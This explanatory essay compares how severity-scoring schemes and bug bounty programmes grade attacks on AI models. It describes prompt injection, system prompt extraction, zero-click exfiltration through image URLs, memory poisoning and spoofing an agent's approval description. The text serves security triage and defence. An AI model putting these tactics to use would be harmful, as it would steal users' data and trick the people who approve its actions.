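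Counting incidents can also mislead. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of 20 risks with a large collection of reported incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data (uncertainty range fourth to eighteenth). Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but thirteenth among the experts, so the kind of harm that CVSS handles worst may be among the most common. The analysis could measure only 17 of the 20 risks, and the agreement between the two rankings was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

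Prompt injection may rank low because victims notice a false answer or a leaked file but never discover the hidden instruction that caused it. Even a perfect count would only show how often prompt injection happens, which is part of risk but not of severity.

### An early test on 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested four existing schemes on attacks against language models. They chose eight published attacks of each of seven types: prompt injection, white-box jailbreaks (which use knowledge of a model's internals), black-box jailbreaks (which do not), evasion (altered text that misleads a model), extraction of data from a model, inference about whether particular data was in its training set, and poisoning of its training or source data.

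Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored every attack using CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the results. DREAD averages five scores out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes financial loss, damage to reputation and violation of privacy. SSVC's most urgent action is "Immediate".

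The averages below come from the scores that the paper lists for each attack.

| Attack type | CVSS range | CVSS average | DREAD average | OWASP average | SSVC "Immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.9–8.5 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 5.4–8.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9–9.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 5.9–7.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 |
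| Extraction | 6.8–8.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Inference | 6.8–8.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 5.3–9.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 7 of 8 |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes' scores vary too little to distinguish these attacks. The DREAD and SSVC results support this conclusion best. The DREAD averages for the seven types lie within half a point of each other, and SSVC assigned its most urgent action to 47 of the 56 attacks. The OWASP averages differ more, with poisoning about 50% above evasion.

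The researchers based their conclusion on how much each factor varied among the eight attacks of a type, not on these averages. For DREAD's damage factor, the standard deviation was less than 10% of the average in five of the seven types. In CVSS, Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks.

However, uniform factors don't necessarily produce uniform scores. The eight prompt injections received CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3, with five in the Medium band, two in High and one in Critical. Four of the published CVSS scores also don't match their vectors. For one black-box jailbreak, the paper gives 5.4, but the formula gives 3.7, which is Low. Correcting it would widen the range.

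The study's design may explain much of the uniformity that remains. The attacks were techniques from research papers, not tied to a product with particular tools, data or users. The raters therefore had to imagine the consequences, and they may have pictured a similar online chatbot each time. Attacks of the same type also resemble each other by definition. For example, every evasion attack received a High integrity impact and no other.

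The study also had no comparison group of ordinary flaws, which often share the same metric values too. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, examined more than 31,000 vulnerability records and found that about 73% had Network as the Attack Vector and 84% had Low complexity. The study's 55 out of 56 is higher, but it is normal in CVSS for most flaws to have the same value on a metric.

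The model raters are another source of doubt. GPT-4o at first gave identical OWASP scores to two different attacks, and changed some of them after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Some of the variation in the results therefore came from the researchers' prompting. Averaging reduces variation by pulling unusual scores towards the middle. The published figures aren't enough to separate these effects from real similarities between the attacks.

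The researchers checked their method on nine older vulnerabilities that people had already scored, and the models reproduced seven of the nine CVSS vectors. But those records dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have reproduced the scores from their training data. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added a record's public identifier to their prompts, accuracy rose sharply because the models could retrieve the published vector from training data.

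The jailbreak scores support the objection about harmful output more strongly. GPT-4o first rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, and the researchers used a leading question to make it reconsider integrity. In the final scores, all eight white-box jailbreaks had a High integrity impact. The black-box jailbreaks were split among High, Low and None, although both groups have much the same aim. The raters had no obvious metric for a prohibited answer and recorded the harm under different metrics.

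Later work partly confirms the study's conclusion. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used CVSS 3.1 and found no direct way to represent attacks that run up a victim's computing costs or trap an agent in a loop of tool calls. Approximating them with existing metrics gave different families of attack similar exploitability values. According to the paper, version 4.0 suits LLM-based systems better.

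*SkillVetBench* (2026), by contrast, found that scores varied by attack type when it applied CVSS 4.0 to actual agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Average scores ranged from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in an agent's stored memory. Prompt injection averaged 3.57. The 2024 study used different categories and a different CVSS version, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that scores vary more between attack types when the scorer has something concrete to examine.

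Scores that vary more are not necessarily more accurate. In *SkillVetBench*, a language-model judge flagged the data-exposure skills as suspicious despite their low scores, because their instructions could lead an agent to leak data. A scale made for AI can also be as uniform as the older schemes. *SkillVetBench* used its own scale with five dimensions designed for agents, and on one of them every malicious category averaged between 2.00 and 2.19 out of 3.

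### How consistently people and models score ordinary software

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users in the winter of 2020–21, each of whom scored four ordinary findings under version 3.1. It focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced scorers had described these metrics as troublesome, so the results probably overstate disagreement on the rest of CVSS.

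For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of participants chose Network as the Attack Vector and 30% chose Local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose Local and 40% chose Network. FIRST's guidance supports the majority in both cases. Agreement was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and the study classes both as poor. The same dispute as in the Acrobat case arises when a coding assistant reads a hostile file from a downloaded project.

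The study also describes a precedent for V3 in stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST's worked example sets User Interaction to Required because the victim has to open the page. The same reasoning would set V3's User Interaction to Required and lower its score from 9.3 to 8.2.

Nine months after a study of CVSS scoring, 59 of its participants scored the same findings again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. That is a share of people, so the proportion of individual ratings that changed may be smaller. The properties of the metrics explained mistakes better than the participants' experience did. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

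Ordinary CVSS users also complain about missing context. Participants made 67 such comments about the impact metrics but only three about User Interaction. They also had trouble scoring findings that cause no damage by themselves, such as a missing browser protection that would matter only if the site had another flaw. CVSS should rate such a finding None, but experts told the researchers that scores vary widely in practice. V2 raises the same difficulty if the system prompt contains nothing secret.

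Language models score vulnerabilities more accurately than a simple guess but still make many mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models the text descriptions of their 31,000 vulnerabilities and compared the models' answers with the official values. GPT-5 did best and got 79.0% of metric values right, compared with 57.4% for always choosing the most common value. On Attack Complexity, it beat that rule by less than one percentage point. If its mistakes on the eight metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get a complete vector right about 15% of the time, though the true figure could be higher if its mistakes tend to fall on the same records.

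The six models also made many of the same mistakes. All of them chose the wrong Availability value for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. Combining their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5% on a test set. The researchers attribute this mainly to descriptions that leave out necessary details. Some of the mistakes may also be defensible judgements, since the official values came from scorers who face the same ambiguities. Averaging three models, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan's method does, would not remove an error they all share.

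Scores from bug-bounty reports can be even harder to check. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tests eight models on HackerOne reports, notes that these reports lack labels for the individual metrics. A reader who disagrees with a score can't see which judgement caused the difference.

None of these studies had a panel score AI findings alongside ordinary flaws, so none measured how much disagreement AI adds. People disagreed over Scope, Attack Vector and User Interaction before language models existed. Severity also depended on the deployment then, but this is a bigger problem for a model that developers can connect to almost any tool. Clearer guidance from FIRST, with worked examples for assistants and agents, could probably settle most arguments about V3, V4 and V5. It would not help with a model that gives its own user a prohibited answer, because CVSS has no metric for that harm.

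## How do software makers grade by consequence instead of technique?

Some software makers avoid many disputes over CVSS metrics by deciding in advance which grade each consequence gets. With a bug bar such as Microsoft's for AI systems, a grader only has to establish what an attacker can achieve and look up the grade. Google and OpenAI make similar judgements in the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws.

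### Microsoft's procedure

As of June 2026, Microsoft divided AI flaws into three groups. Inference manipulation changes a model's response to an individual request. Model manipulation corrupts a model during training. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's ordinary interface to infer information about its training data, its design or other people's inputs.

Microsoft gives prompt injection and input perturbation the same severity grade if they have the same consequence. In input perturbation, an attacker alters a valid input, such as a photograph, so that the model misreads it. Both techniques are types of inference manipulation.

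A grader starts with what the injection lets the attacker do. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, the table lists "Content-related issue" instead of a grade. If the attacker can take data or perform privileged actions, the flaw is gradable only if the data or privileges belong to another user. Someone who tricks an assistant into showing them their own mail, for example, has not found a gradable flaw.

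The grader then asks what the victim has to do. The finding is Critical if the attack needs no user interaction, and Important if it needs some, such as a click. So V3 is Critical and V4 is Important, although the attacker gets the same mail in both. The grader doesn't have to decide where one security authority ends and another begins, a question that was part of the disagreement over EchoLeak.

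Graders still have to use judgement. Microsoft doesn't define "privileged actions" in the table, so they could disagree about whether adding a calendar entry counts. They could also disagree about how to grade a case where the user clicks "Allow" on every request without reading it. Microsoft calls the table a set of guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a grader may depart from the listed grade.

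### Grades that depend on the data

For inferential information disclosure, the grade depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft's bug bar for online services defines four classes of data. Data is Highly Confidential if disclosing, changing or destroying it would significantly harm the business, its shareholders, partners or customers, and Confidential if the harm would be moderate. General data is business data not intended for the public, and Public data is meant for anyone.

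The AI bug bar combines these classes with what the attacker learns:

| What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| An accurate copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
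| Another user's input to the model | Important | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

These grades apply only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the answer. A lucky guess about someone's medical history doesn't count.

Most of the ordering makes sense, since a copy of a record usually reveals more than the fact that the record was used. But if a hospital trains a model only on its own cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The table would still rate that inference Moderate at most, unless the grader treated it as disclosing a sensitive attribute.

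The technique still affects the grade. Microsoft rates a finding Important if an attacker can extract another user's confidential input through the model, and Critical if the attacker can take the same text with a zero-click prompt injection. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because an injection often lets the attacker choose the victim and the data.

The prompt-injection grades don't depend on the class of data. A zero-click injection that leaks another user's unimportant notes is Critical if the grader follows the table literally. Under the online-services bug bar, a flaw that lets an unprivileged user view non-sensitive data without permission is Moderate. Microsoft added this second bug bar to its Copilot bounty in February 2025 (*Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program*, 2025), so both tables can apply to the same leak.

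### Why content has no grade

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. The bug bar's questions about data and privileges don't help grade an offensive answer. In its ratings for AI models, Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, also classes harmful content as a safety issue and does not treat safety issues as security vulnerabilities.

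Makers also consider whether the model added anything to the harm. In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded potentially harmful uses that were already possible with other tools. One example was using a model to find a flaw in open-source software when a public code-analysis tool could find the same flaw. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

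A maker that excludes content problems in this way may still consider some content harmful. OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms and has used them to look for dangerous biological content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Microsoft accepts reports of content problems through its security portal, under the heading "AI derived harm", even though its Copilot bounty doesn't pay for them.

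Microsoft's table uses "Content-related issue" for every form of V1, harmless or dangerous, so an outsider can't tell which is more urgent. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, proposes grading content on the same scale as other findings. Prohibited output that someone could act on, such as malware, would be High, and merely embarrassing output would be Medium. 0DIN already rates "Content Manipulation" High, but defines it to include poisoned training data and generated scripts that affect end users, so the grade partly reflects ordinary security consequences.

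### What has changed since August 2023

Microsoft's original rules, from August 2023, were broader. Microsoft called the attack "command injection", partly because the hostile instruction could arrive in an image instead of text, and rated it more severe if other users saw the manipulated response or if the response affected decisions about them. The altered summary in V1 would have met that condition, but it has no grade now because the attacker neither takes data nor performs a privileged action.

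The current table also puts all system prompt extraction out of scope, whereas in 2023 its severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Model poisoning that affects only the attacker was out of scope in 2023 but is now rated Low, and poisoning that affects other users can be rated Critical.

Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix, although it expected the pace of discovery to keep rising. A stable bar helps anyone who compares grades over time, because a stricter threshold would make the product look safer even if its flaws had not changed.

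### What the bounty programmes accept

The rules below come from three programmes that reward AI findings. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks that programme covers. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is for problems that may not qualify as conventional vulnerabilities.

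| Programme and date | What it rewards | What it excludes | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, revised 7 April 2026 | Critical, Important and Moderate flaws under either bug bar | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, content | Steps that work on the latest version, a conversation identifier and a demonstrated security impact |
| Google AI, announced 6 October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive information, theft of model parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Content problems, which users can report inside each product | For phishing, a convincing way to attack |
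| OpenAI safety, launched 25 March 2026 | Hijacked agents that do harm or leak a user's information, prohibited actions at scale on OpenAI's website, exposure of proprietary information | Jailbreaks and other content-policy bypasses without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | A minimum success rate for hijacked agents, and "plausible and material harm" for other harmful actions |

All three programmes reward reports of injected instructions that lead to the theft of a user's data, but none pays for an injection merely because the model obeyed it. They differ more on the cases in between. Google counts lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment as a consequence in itself, while Microsoft's bug bar has no separate entry for it. Google also covers some attacks that enable phishing, including hostile page code that stays on a Google-branded site and reaches other users.

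Google and OpenAI each have a way to handle findings that fit more than one category. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover the programme that the AI scheme extends, distinguish a vulnerability from an abuse risk. A vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, such as a mail assistant's ability to send mail, and needs protections around it. Google now has one panel for both kinds of report, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that it will award the highest amount available under either set of rewards. At OpenAI, the safety and security teams can pass reports to each other.

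OpenAI's separate security bounty covers conventional flaws, such as those that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions. The safety programme also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other applications. According to DIGIT, OpenAI wants MCP reports that show real-world harm, such as someone reading data without authorisation or acting through another person's account.

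Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, publishes a taxonomy that assigns a default priority to each type of flaw. It rates "Excessive Agency/Permission Manipulation" P2, the second-highest priority. In this type of flaw, a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its maker intended, and an attacker uses them to obtain sensitive data or make the model do something unexpected. A default priority helps companies with little experience of AI findings, but this category is defined by its cause, so a model that can delete every customer's records starts at the same priority as one that can reveal a few lines of source code.

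OpenAI runs its safety bounty on Bugcrowd but sets its own scope and standard of proof, so a researcher can't tell from Bugcrowd's default priority for a type of flaw whether OpenAI will accept a report.

### What a payment says about severity

Bounty payments usually rise with severity, but they also depend on other factors, such as the quality of the report. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a Critical inference manipulation in Copilot, up to $4,000 for an Important one, up to $1,000 for a Moderate one and nothing for a Low one. The lowest award for a Critical inference manipulation is $2,000, half of what an excellent report of an Important one can earn.

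The type of flaw makes an even larger difference. A Critical code injection in the same product can earn $30,000. Even an Important one can earn $20,000, more than twice the maximum for a Critical prompt injection, so the amounts depend on more than severity. Code injection may require more skill to find, or Microsoft may consider its typical damage greater even at the same grade.

Payments can also change while the grade stays the same. Under its December 2024 rules, Microsoft paid up to $30,000 for a Critical inference manipulation, but the maximum has since fallen by almost three-quarters. The company doesn't explain the reduction. It may have been receiving more reports or decided to spend more on other flaws, so the lower maximum isn't evidence that stealing a user's mail has become less harmful.

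Makers also use money to direct researchers' attention. For a live hacking event, Microsoft offered temporary bonuses for Important and Critical findings in chosen categories, including prompt injection. It may pay nothing for a severe finding if someone has already disclosed it or if Microsoft is already working on a broad defence against that type of attack.

Google's payments depend on both the consequence and the product. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A flaw that exposes sensitive data to theft earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. For flagship products, Google's maximum is higher for unauthorised changes than for stolen data, whereas Microsoft's bug bar gives both the same grade.

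Google pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, although Microsoft grades the theft of confidential model weights as Critical. The program's overall maximum of $30,000 includes bonuses for exceptional reports.

OpenAI pays up to $7,500 through its safety bounty, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and up to $100,000 through its security bounty, according to DIGIT. Researchers therefore have a reason to care which team receives a report about a hijacked agent. The two maximums don't show what OpenAI would pay for findings with equal consequences, though, because the larger one may go to a far more damaging flaw.

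Payments are therefore the best guide to severity within a single programme, for one type of flaw and one set of rules. They are a poor basis for comparing severity between companies.

### The case for grading by consequence

A bug bar is quick to use, and the reporter can check the grade against the same table. Two reports with different wording but the same effect get the same grade.

Grading by consequence also keeps attention on harm. The tianpan.co post warns against a single "AI safety" category that combines rude answers, leaked system prompts, stolen customer data and destructive actions by agents. In such a category, trivial reports bury the dangerous ones. A consequence table separates them early, and researchers know before they start that making a model forget its instructions won't earn much.

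Red Hat's top two grades for AI models are almost the same as Microsoft's grades for prompt injection. An attack that reads, changes or deletes other users' data, or performs a privileged action for another user, is Critical if it is easy and requires no user interaction, and Important if it requires some interaction.

Red Hat and Microsoft don't agree on every consequence. Red Hat rates data poisoning through hostile fine-tuning as Low, even if the model later produces wrong or malicious data. Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if the model's output reaches other users or affects decisions about them. This may be partly because Red Hat is rating models that it supplies to customers, while Microsoft's table covers products and services in which it often knows how people will use the output. A customer who compares the two ratings without reading the definitions could draw the wrong conclusion.

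### What a demonstration can miss

The grade depends on someone finding the full consequence. Suppose a researcher makes the mail assistant obey a hostile email but doesn't discover that the assistant can also send mail. Under Microsoft's table, the researcher has a content-related issue, while a colleague who reports the same weakness and discovers the sending tool has a Critical finding.

That gap was large in Semantic Kernel. A tester who only made the hotel-search agent return strange results would have shown manipulated output, but those results would not have revealed that a prompt could also run code on the host.

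Program rules also limit what researchers can try. Microsoft's December 2024 rules prohibited access to anyone else's data and required researchers to stop if they came across customer data. Researchers could create several test accounts and show that one could attack another. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar rule at OpenAI, where researchers must own any account they use as a victim. Test accounts are enough to prove V3, but they may not show what an injection could do in a company where the assistant can approve invoices.

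Rewarding only the final consequence encourages researchers to keep looking. The tianpan.co post recommends paying extra for a complete attack chain because researchers who are paid for the first step may stop there. But a researcher who expects nothing for an incomplete chain may keep a promising weakness private for weeks. The maker is often better placed to finish the investigation, because an outsider can't inspect the assistant's full list of tools or its internal permissions.

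Microsoft's bug bar for Windows partly addresses this problem. If a flaw and a feature that works as designed can together produce a more serious class of vulnerability, the flaw gets the more serious rating. Applied to an assistant, this rule would prevent a maker from dismissing an injection just because the mail tool works correctly. The grader still has to know that the dangerous feature exists and that the injection can reach it.

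The list of possible consequences is also incomplete. In 2026 Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy of failures in AI agents, based on twelve months of attacks by its own testers on deployed systems. The taxonomy's first version included memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an assistant's memory. The instruction may at first change only the assistant's answers, and would then have no severity under the bug bar. If the maker later lets the assistant make payments, the same instruction could cause it to send money to the attacker. Under the grades in the tianpan.co post, instructions that persist across sessions or users would be Critical from the start.

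A grader who counts every imaginable future use will rate almost every injection Critical. It is more practical to grade the worst consequence that the maker can show with the product's present tools and data, including combinations the reporter didn't try. The maker should keep instruction override on record even if it has no grade yet, and reassess it whenever the assistant gets a new tool, a new data source or a longer memory.

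## What grade does each kind of finding earn?

A grader who rates findings by their consequences has to consider different facts for instruction override, system prompt extraction, data exposure and unauthorised action. For example, an altered answer matters mainly if someone relies on it, while an unauthorised action is worse if nobody can undo it.

### Instruction override alone

In V1, the attacker only alters a summary. Microsoft has no grade for this. As of June 2026, it only marked such content as in or out of scope for investigation, considering factors such as the depth of the response and whether the information was available elsewhere. Its areas of concern include false content meant to manipulate "public understanding", which fits election propaganda better than a lie aimed at one person's inbox.

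An override is more serious when more people see the result. V1 misleads one user, but an attacker who plants text in a document that the assistant consults for everyone can mislead all users. HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, the bug-bounty platform's guidance to its customers as of November 2025, lists the second case as an example of a Critical finding, even if users see only misleading content.

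It also matters whether anyone will act on the answer. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes how the consultancy's staff got past a bot's filter in a test and made it give inaccurate information about drugs. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine relies on that answer far more than a reader relies on a newsletter summary. But the tester still has to show that an attacker could get the false answer to a patient. If testers can only mislead themselves, they have shown that the bot is unreliable, but the attack endangers nobody else.

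Microsoft's rules on spoofing in its bug bar for Windows are a useful precedent. Spoofing means showing the user a deceptive display, such as a false address in a browser's address bar. Microsoft rates it Important if users must rely on the display for a "trust decision", meaning that they act because they believe the information comes from a particular source. It is Moderate if users are merely accustomed to trusting the display, and Low if it is only one part of a larger attack. Microsoft doesn't apply these rules to AI answers, but they would be a sensible way to grade the different forms of V1. A joke in a summary would stay ungraded, while a false statement that the assistant had verified a message from the user's bank could be Moderate or Important.

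Software can rely on a model's answer too. As of March 2025, Google's rules counted a misclassification if an attacker could reliably cause it in a security control and abuse it, but not a wrong answer with no compelling attack scenario. The same malicious sentence could therefore be trivial if it distorted a summary but serious if it caused an error in a filter that decides which emails are safe to deliver.

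### System prompt extraction

The sharpest disagreement is over V2, in which a user extracts the system prompt. Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability, however the user obtains the prompt. Anthropic takes the same view in a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. The company says that techniques for revealing the system prompt are not cybersecurity risks, that it doesn't intend to prevent them, and that it publishes its prompts itself.

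An attacker gains nothing by extracting a system prompt that has already been published. However, many companies build products on someone else's model and write their own system prompts. Anthropic's policy on its own prompts is not evidence that leaking those companies' prompts would be harmless.

Bug-bounty companies sometimes rate prompt extraction higher. HackerOne's guidance gives an assistant that reveals "hidden system prompts" as an example of a High finding, with a payment of $5,000. The same guidance rates the leak of a model's "original conditioning prompt(s)" as Low, with a payment of $500, if the information is not sensitive. The two descriptions could refer to the same text, so a customer who copies these criteria will have to decide what makes a prompt sensitive.

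Two of 0DIN's pages have a similar conflict. *AI Bug Bounty* lists system prompt extraction as Medium, worth $2,500. As of June 2026, *Program Scope* listed it at $100, below the programme's lowest general tier of $500, and marked it "N/A" for every model on the list. *Program Scope* is the more detailed page, and it suggests that 0DIN has largely stopped paying for the extraction of these models' prompts.

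OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives extraction its own place in a list of ten major risks, but OWASP and Microsoft disagree less about the danger than that suggests. OWASP says that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that disclosing it "does not present the real risk". It points out that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the product. OWASP is mainly advising developers on what to keep out of a prompt, while Microsoft is telling researchers what to report.

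OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. According to the security company Invicti, OWASP renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it to cover any hidden operational context. This includes tool descriptions and policy documents that the application adds to the model's input, according to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* by SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in security. SecureFlag rates the impact from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and how much the application relies on keeping it secret.

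A prompt leak that contains no secrets arguably still deserves a grade, because it can help with another attack. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker obtains the names and parameters of the assistant's tools and can then write more precise injections. Microsoft reasons similarly about Windows, where a leak can be rated Important if it helps an attacker predict the layout of a computer's memory. But that leak defeats a defence, because Windows deliberately randomises its memory layout to make it unpredictable. A prompt leak defeats no defence if the developer has followed OWASP's advice not to rely on the prompt's secrecy. Low therefore seems the highest reasonable grade for a prompt leak without secrets, unless the tester shows an attack that fails without the leaked information.

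#### A prompt that contains a credential

Suppose the mail assistant's system prompt contains an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. A user extracts the prompt, copies the key and uses it outside the assistant. The grade should now depend on what the key gives access to.

Microsoft rates default administrator credentials that open an important resource as Critical in its bug bar for online services. A key that gives administrator access to every customer's mail deserves the same grade. A key that only reads a public calendar of holidays might be Low, and one that the developer has already cancelled is harmless. The tester should check whether the key works and what it permits, within the programme's rules.

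Microsoft's exclusion of prompt extraction doesn't settle how it would treat a working key found that way. The clearest report would describe the finding as a usable credential stored where users can read it, and mention the extraction only as the method used to find it. That description also points to the right fix, which is to cancel the key and keep its replacement out of the prompt. If the model were only trained to refuse requests for its prompt, another user could still get the key by wording the request differently.

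#### A prompt that contains an access rule

Suppose the prompt contains a rule that only managers may search the salary files. If the file server checks each user's rights, an employee who reads the rule still can't open the files, so the leak is at most Low.

If the model is the only thing enforcing the rule, an employee may get the files by claiming to be a manager. Microsoft's bug bar for online services assigns a rating of Important when unprivileged users can access data meant for privileged ones. An employee might try this claim without having seen the prompt, so the flaw is the lack of a permission check outside the model. Extracting the prompt only makes that flaw easier to find.

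OWASP's example is less clear on this point. It describes a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and OWASP says that knowing the limit lets attackers exceed it. That follows only if the chatbot enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system enforces it, a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

### Data exposure

The grade for a data leak depends first on whose data is exposed. HackerOne rates exposure of the current user's sensitive information Low, another user's Medium, and broad disclosure High. Microsoft calls the highest security boundary in its cloud services a tenant, which usually corresponds to one customer organisation. It rates missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data Critical, but a flaw counts as cross-tenant only if an attacker can reach any other tenant, rather than just one predetermined tenant.

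Sensitivity is hard to judge from the type of data alone. In its Windows bug bar, Microsoft rates the covert collection of personal details, such as phone numbers, as Important, and a leak that reveals only whether a particular file exists as Moderate. That ranking is usually reasonable, but if a company is secretly planning to buy a competitor, the existence of a folder with the competitor's name may be enough to reveal the plan.

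HackerOne and Microsoft differ on whether the amount of data stolen affects the grade. HackerOne's High grade requires broad disclosure, whereas Microsoft's AI bug bar gives a zero-click injection the same grade whether it steals one message or the whole mailbox. Counting messages can mislead, since a single email may contain a password. A more useful test is whether the attacker can choose what to take and repeat the theft. An attacker who can do both will eventually get the valuable message, even if each attempt returns only one.

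Finally, the attacker needs a way to receive the data. If a hostile email makes the assistant search private files but the assistant shows the results only to the files' owner, nobody has learned anything they shouldn't. The finding is still worth recording because the attacker controls the search and could steal the data through any outgoing channel.

Such channels are easy to overlook. In V4, the assistant puts private text into a link, which the user has to click. If it put the text into the web address of an image instead, a mail program that loads images automatically would request that address from the attacker's server, which would record the text without any click. V4 would then be as serious as V3, although the hostile email would have barely changed. A tester who finds V4 should try an image before reporting it.

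### Unauthorised action

When an injected assistant acts, it uses someone's rights, and the extent of those rights largely determines the possible damage. Web security has a close parallel in cross-site request forgery, where a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request that the visitor never intended. The receiving site accepts it because the visitor is logged in. Microsoft's bug bar for online services arranges these attacks by what the request does:

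| Forged request | Microsoft's grade |
|---|---|
| Resets any user's credentials through an administrator's rights | Critical |
| Changes a user's email address, so that the attacker can take over the account | Important |
| Makes a minor change, such as adding a personal note to an account | Moderate |
| Submits a form that needs no login | Low |

This scale for forged web requests would help define "privileged actions", a phrase that Microsoft's AI bug bar leaves undefined. By analogy, a prompt injection that adds a calendar entry would be Moderate, and one that resets other people's passwords would be Critical. The analogy isn't exact, because a forged web request usually requires the victim to visit a page, while an assistant may read a hostile email during ordinary use.

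The next factor is whether anyone can reverse the action. Microsoft's Windows bug bar uses the related idea of persistence. It rates lasting changes to user data or significant settings on a user's computer Important, and changes that disappear after a restart Low. With assistants, how long a change lasts may not match how easily the user can undo the harm. Sending an email leaves no setting behind, but the user can't recall it once the attacker has read it. The forwarding rule in V5 lasts until someone deletes it, which takes a minute, but deleting it doesn't retrieve the mail it has already forwarded.

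The same is true of physical devices. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Google gives the example of an injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. The owner can lock the door again immediately, but a burglar may already be inside. A grader should therefore ask whether anyone can reverse the harm, not just the setting.

#### When a person has to approve the action

An approval step can prevent V3 and V5 if the user notices a problem. Makers commonly lower a grade when an attack needs the user's cooperation. Microsoft's Windows rules grade many attacks that succeed despite warnings or prompts as Important. The grade depends on whether "a prompt of some form exists", not on how well the prompt works or how likely users are to click through it.

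This convention is practical because two graders can agree that a dialog appeared without guessing how carefully people read it. But it also rewards a maker for adding a useless dialog. Making a mail assistant ask "Continue?" before every action could lower V5 from Critical to Important, even if users learn within a day to press the button automatically.

A user's approval is a meaningful check on an assistant if the request states that the assistant will forward all future mail to an unfamiliar address, and if ordinary software generates that description. If the model writes the description, an attacker can use the hostile email to tell it to call the forwarding rule a backup. The user then approves a backup that doesn't exist, and the attack resembles spoofing. An earlier choice to "always allow" the tool provides no check either, because the user made it before the hostile email arrived.

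It seems reasonable to lower the grade only when the confirmation prompt accurately shows the specific action and its target, and even then only slightly. Microsoft never lowers the rating of an attack that gains extra privileges on Windows below Important merely because it requires user interaction.

### Grades for the five findings

The next table grades the five findings under Microsoft's AI bug bar as of June 2026, assuming that each attack works reliably and that the system prompt in V2 contains no credentials or access rules.

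| Variant | Grade | Reason | Where other rules would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, altered summary | None | The attacker only influences the output | HackerOne: Critical if every user sees planted content |
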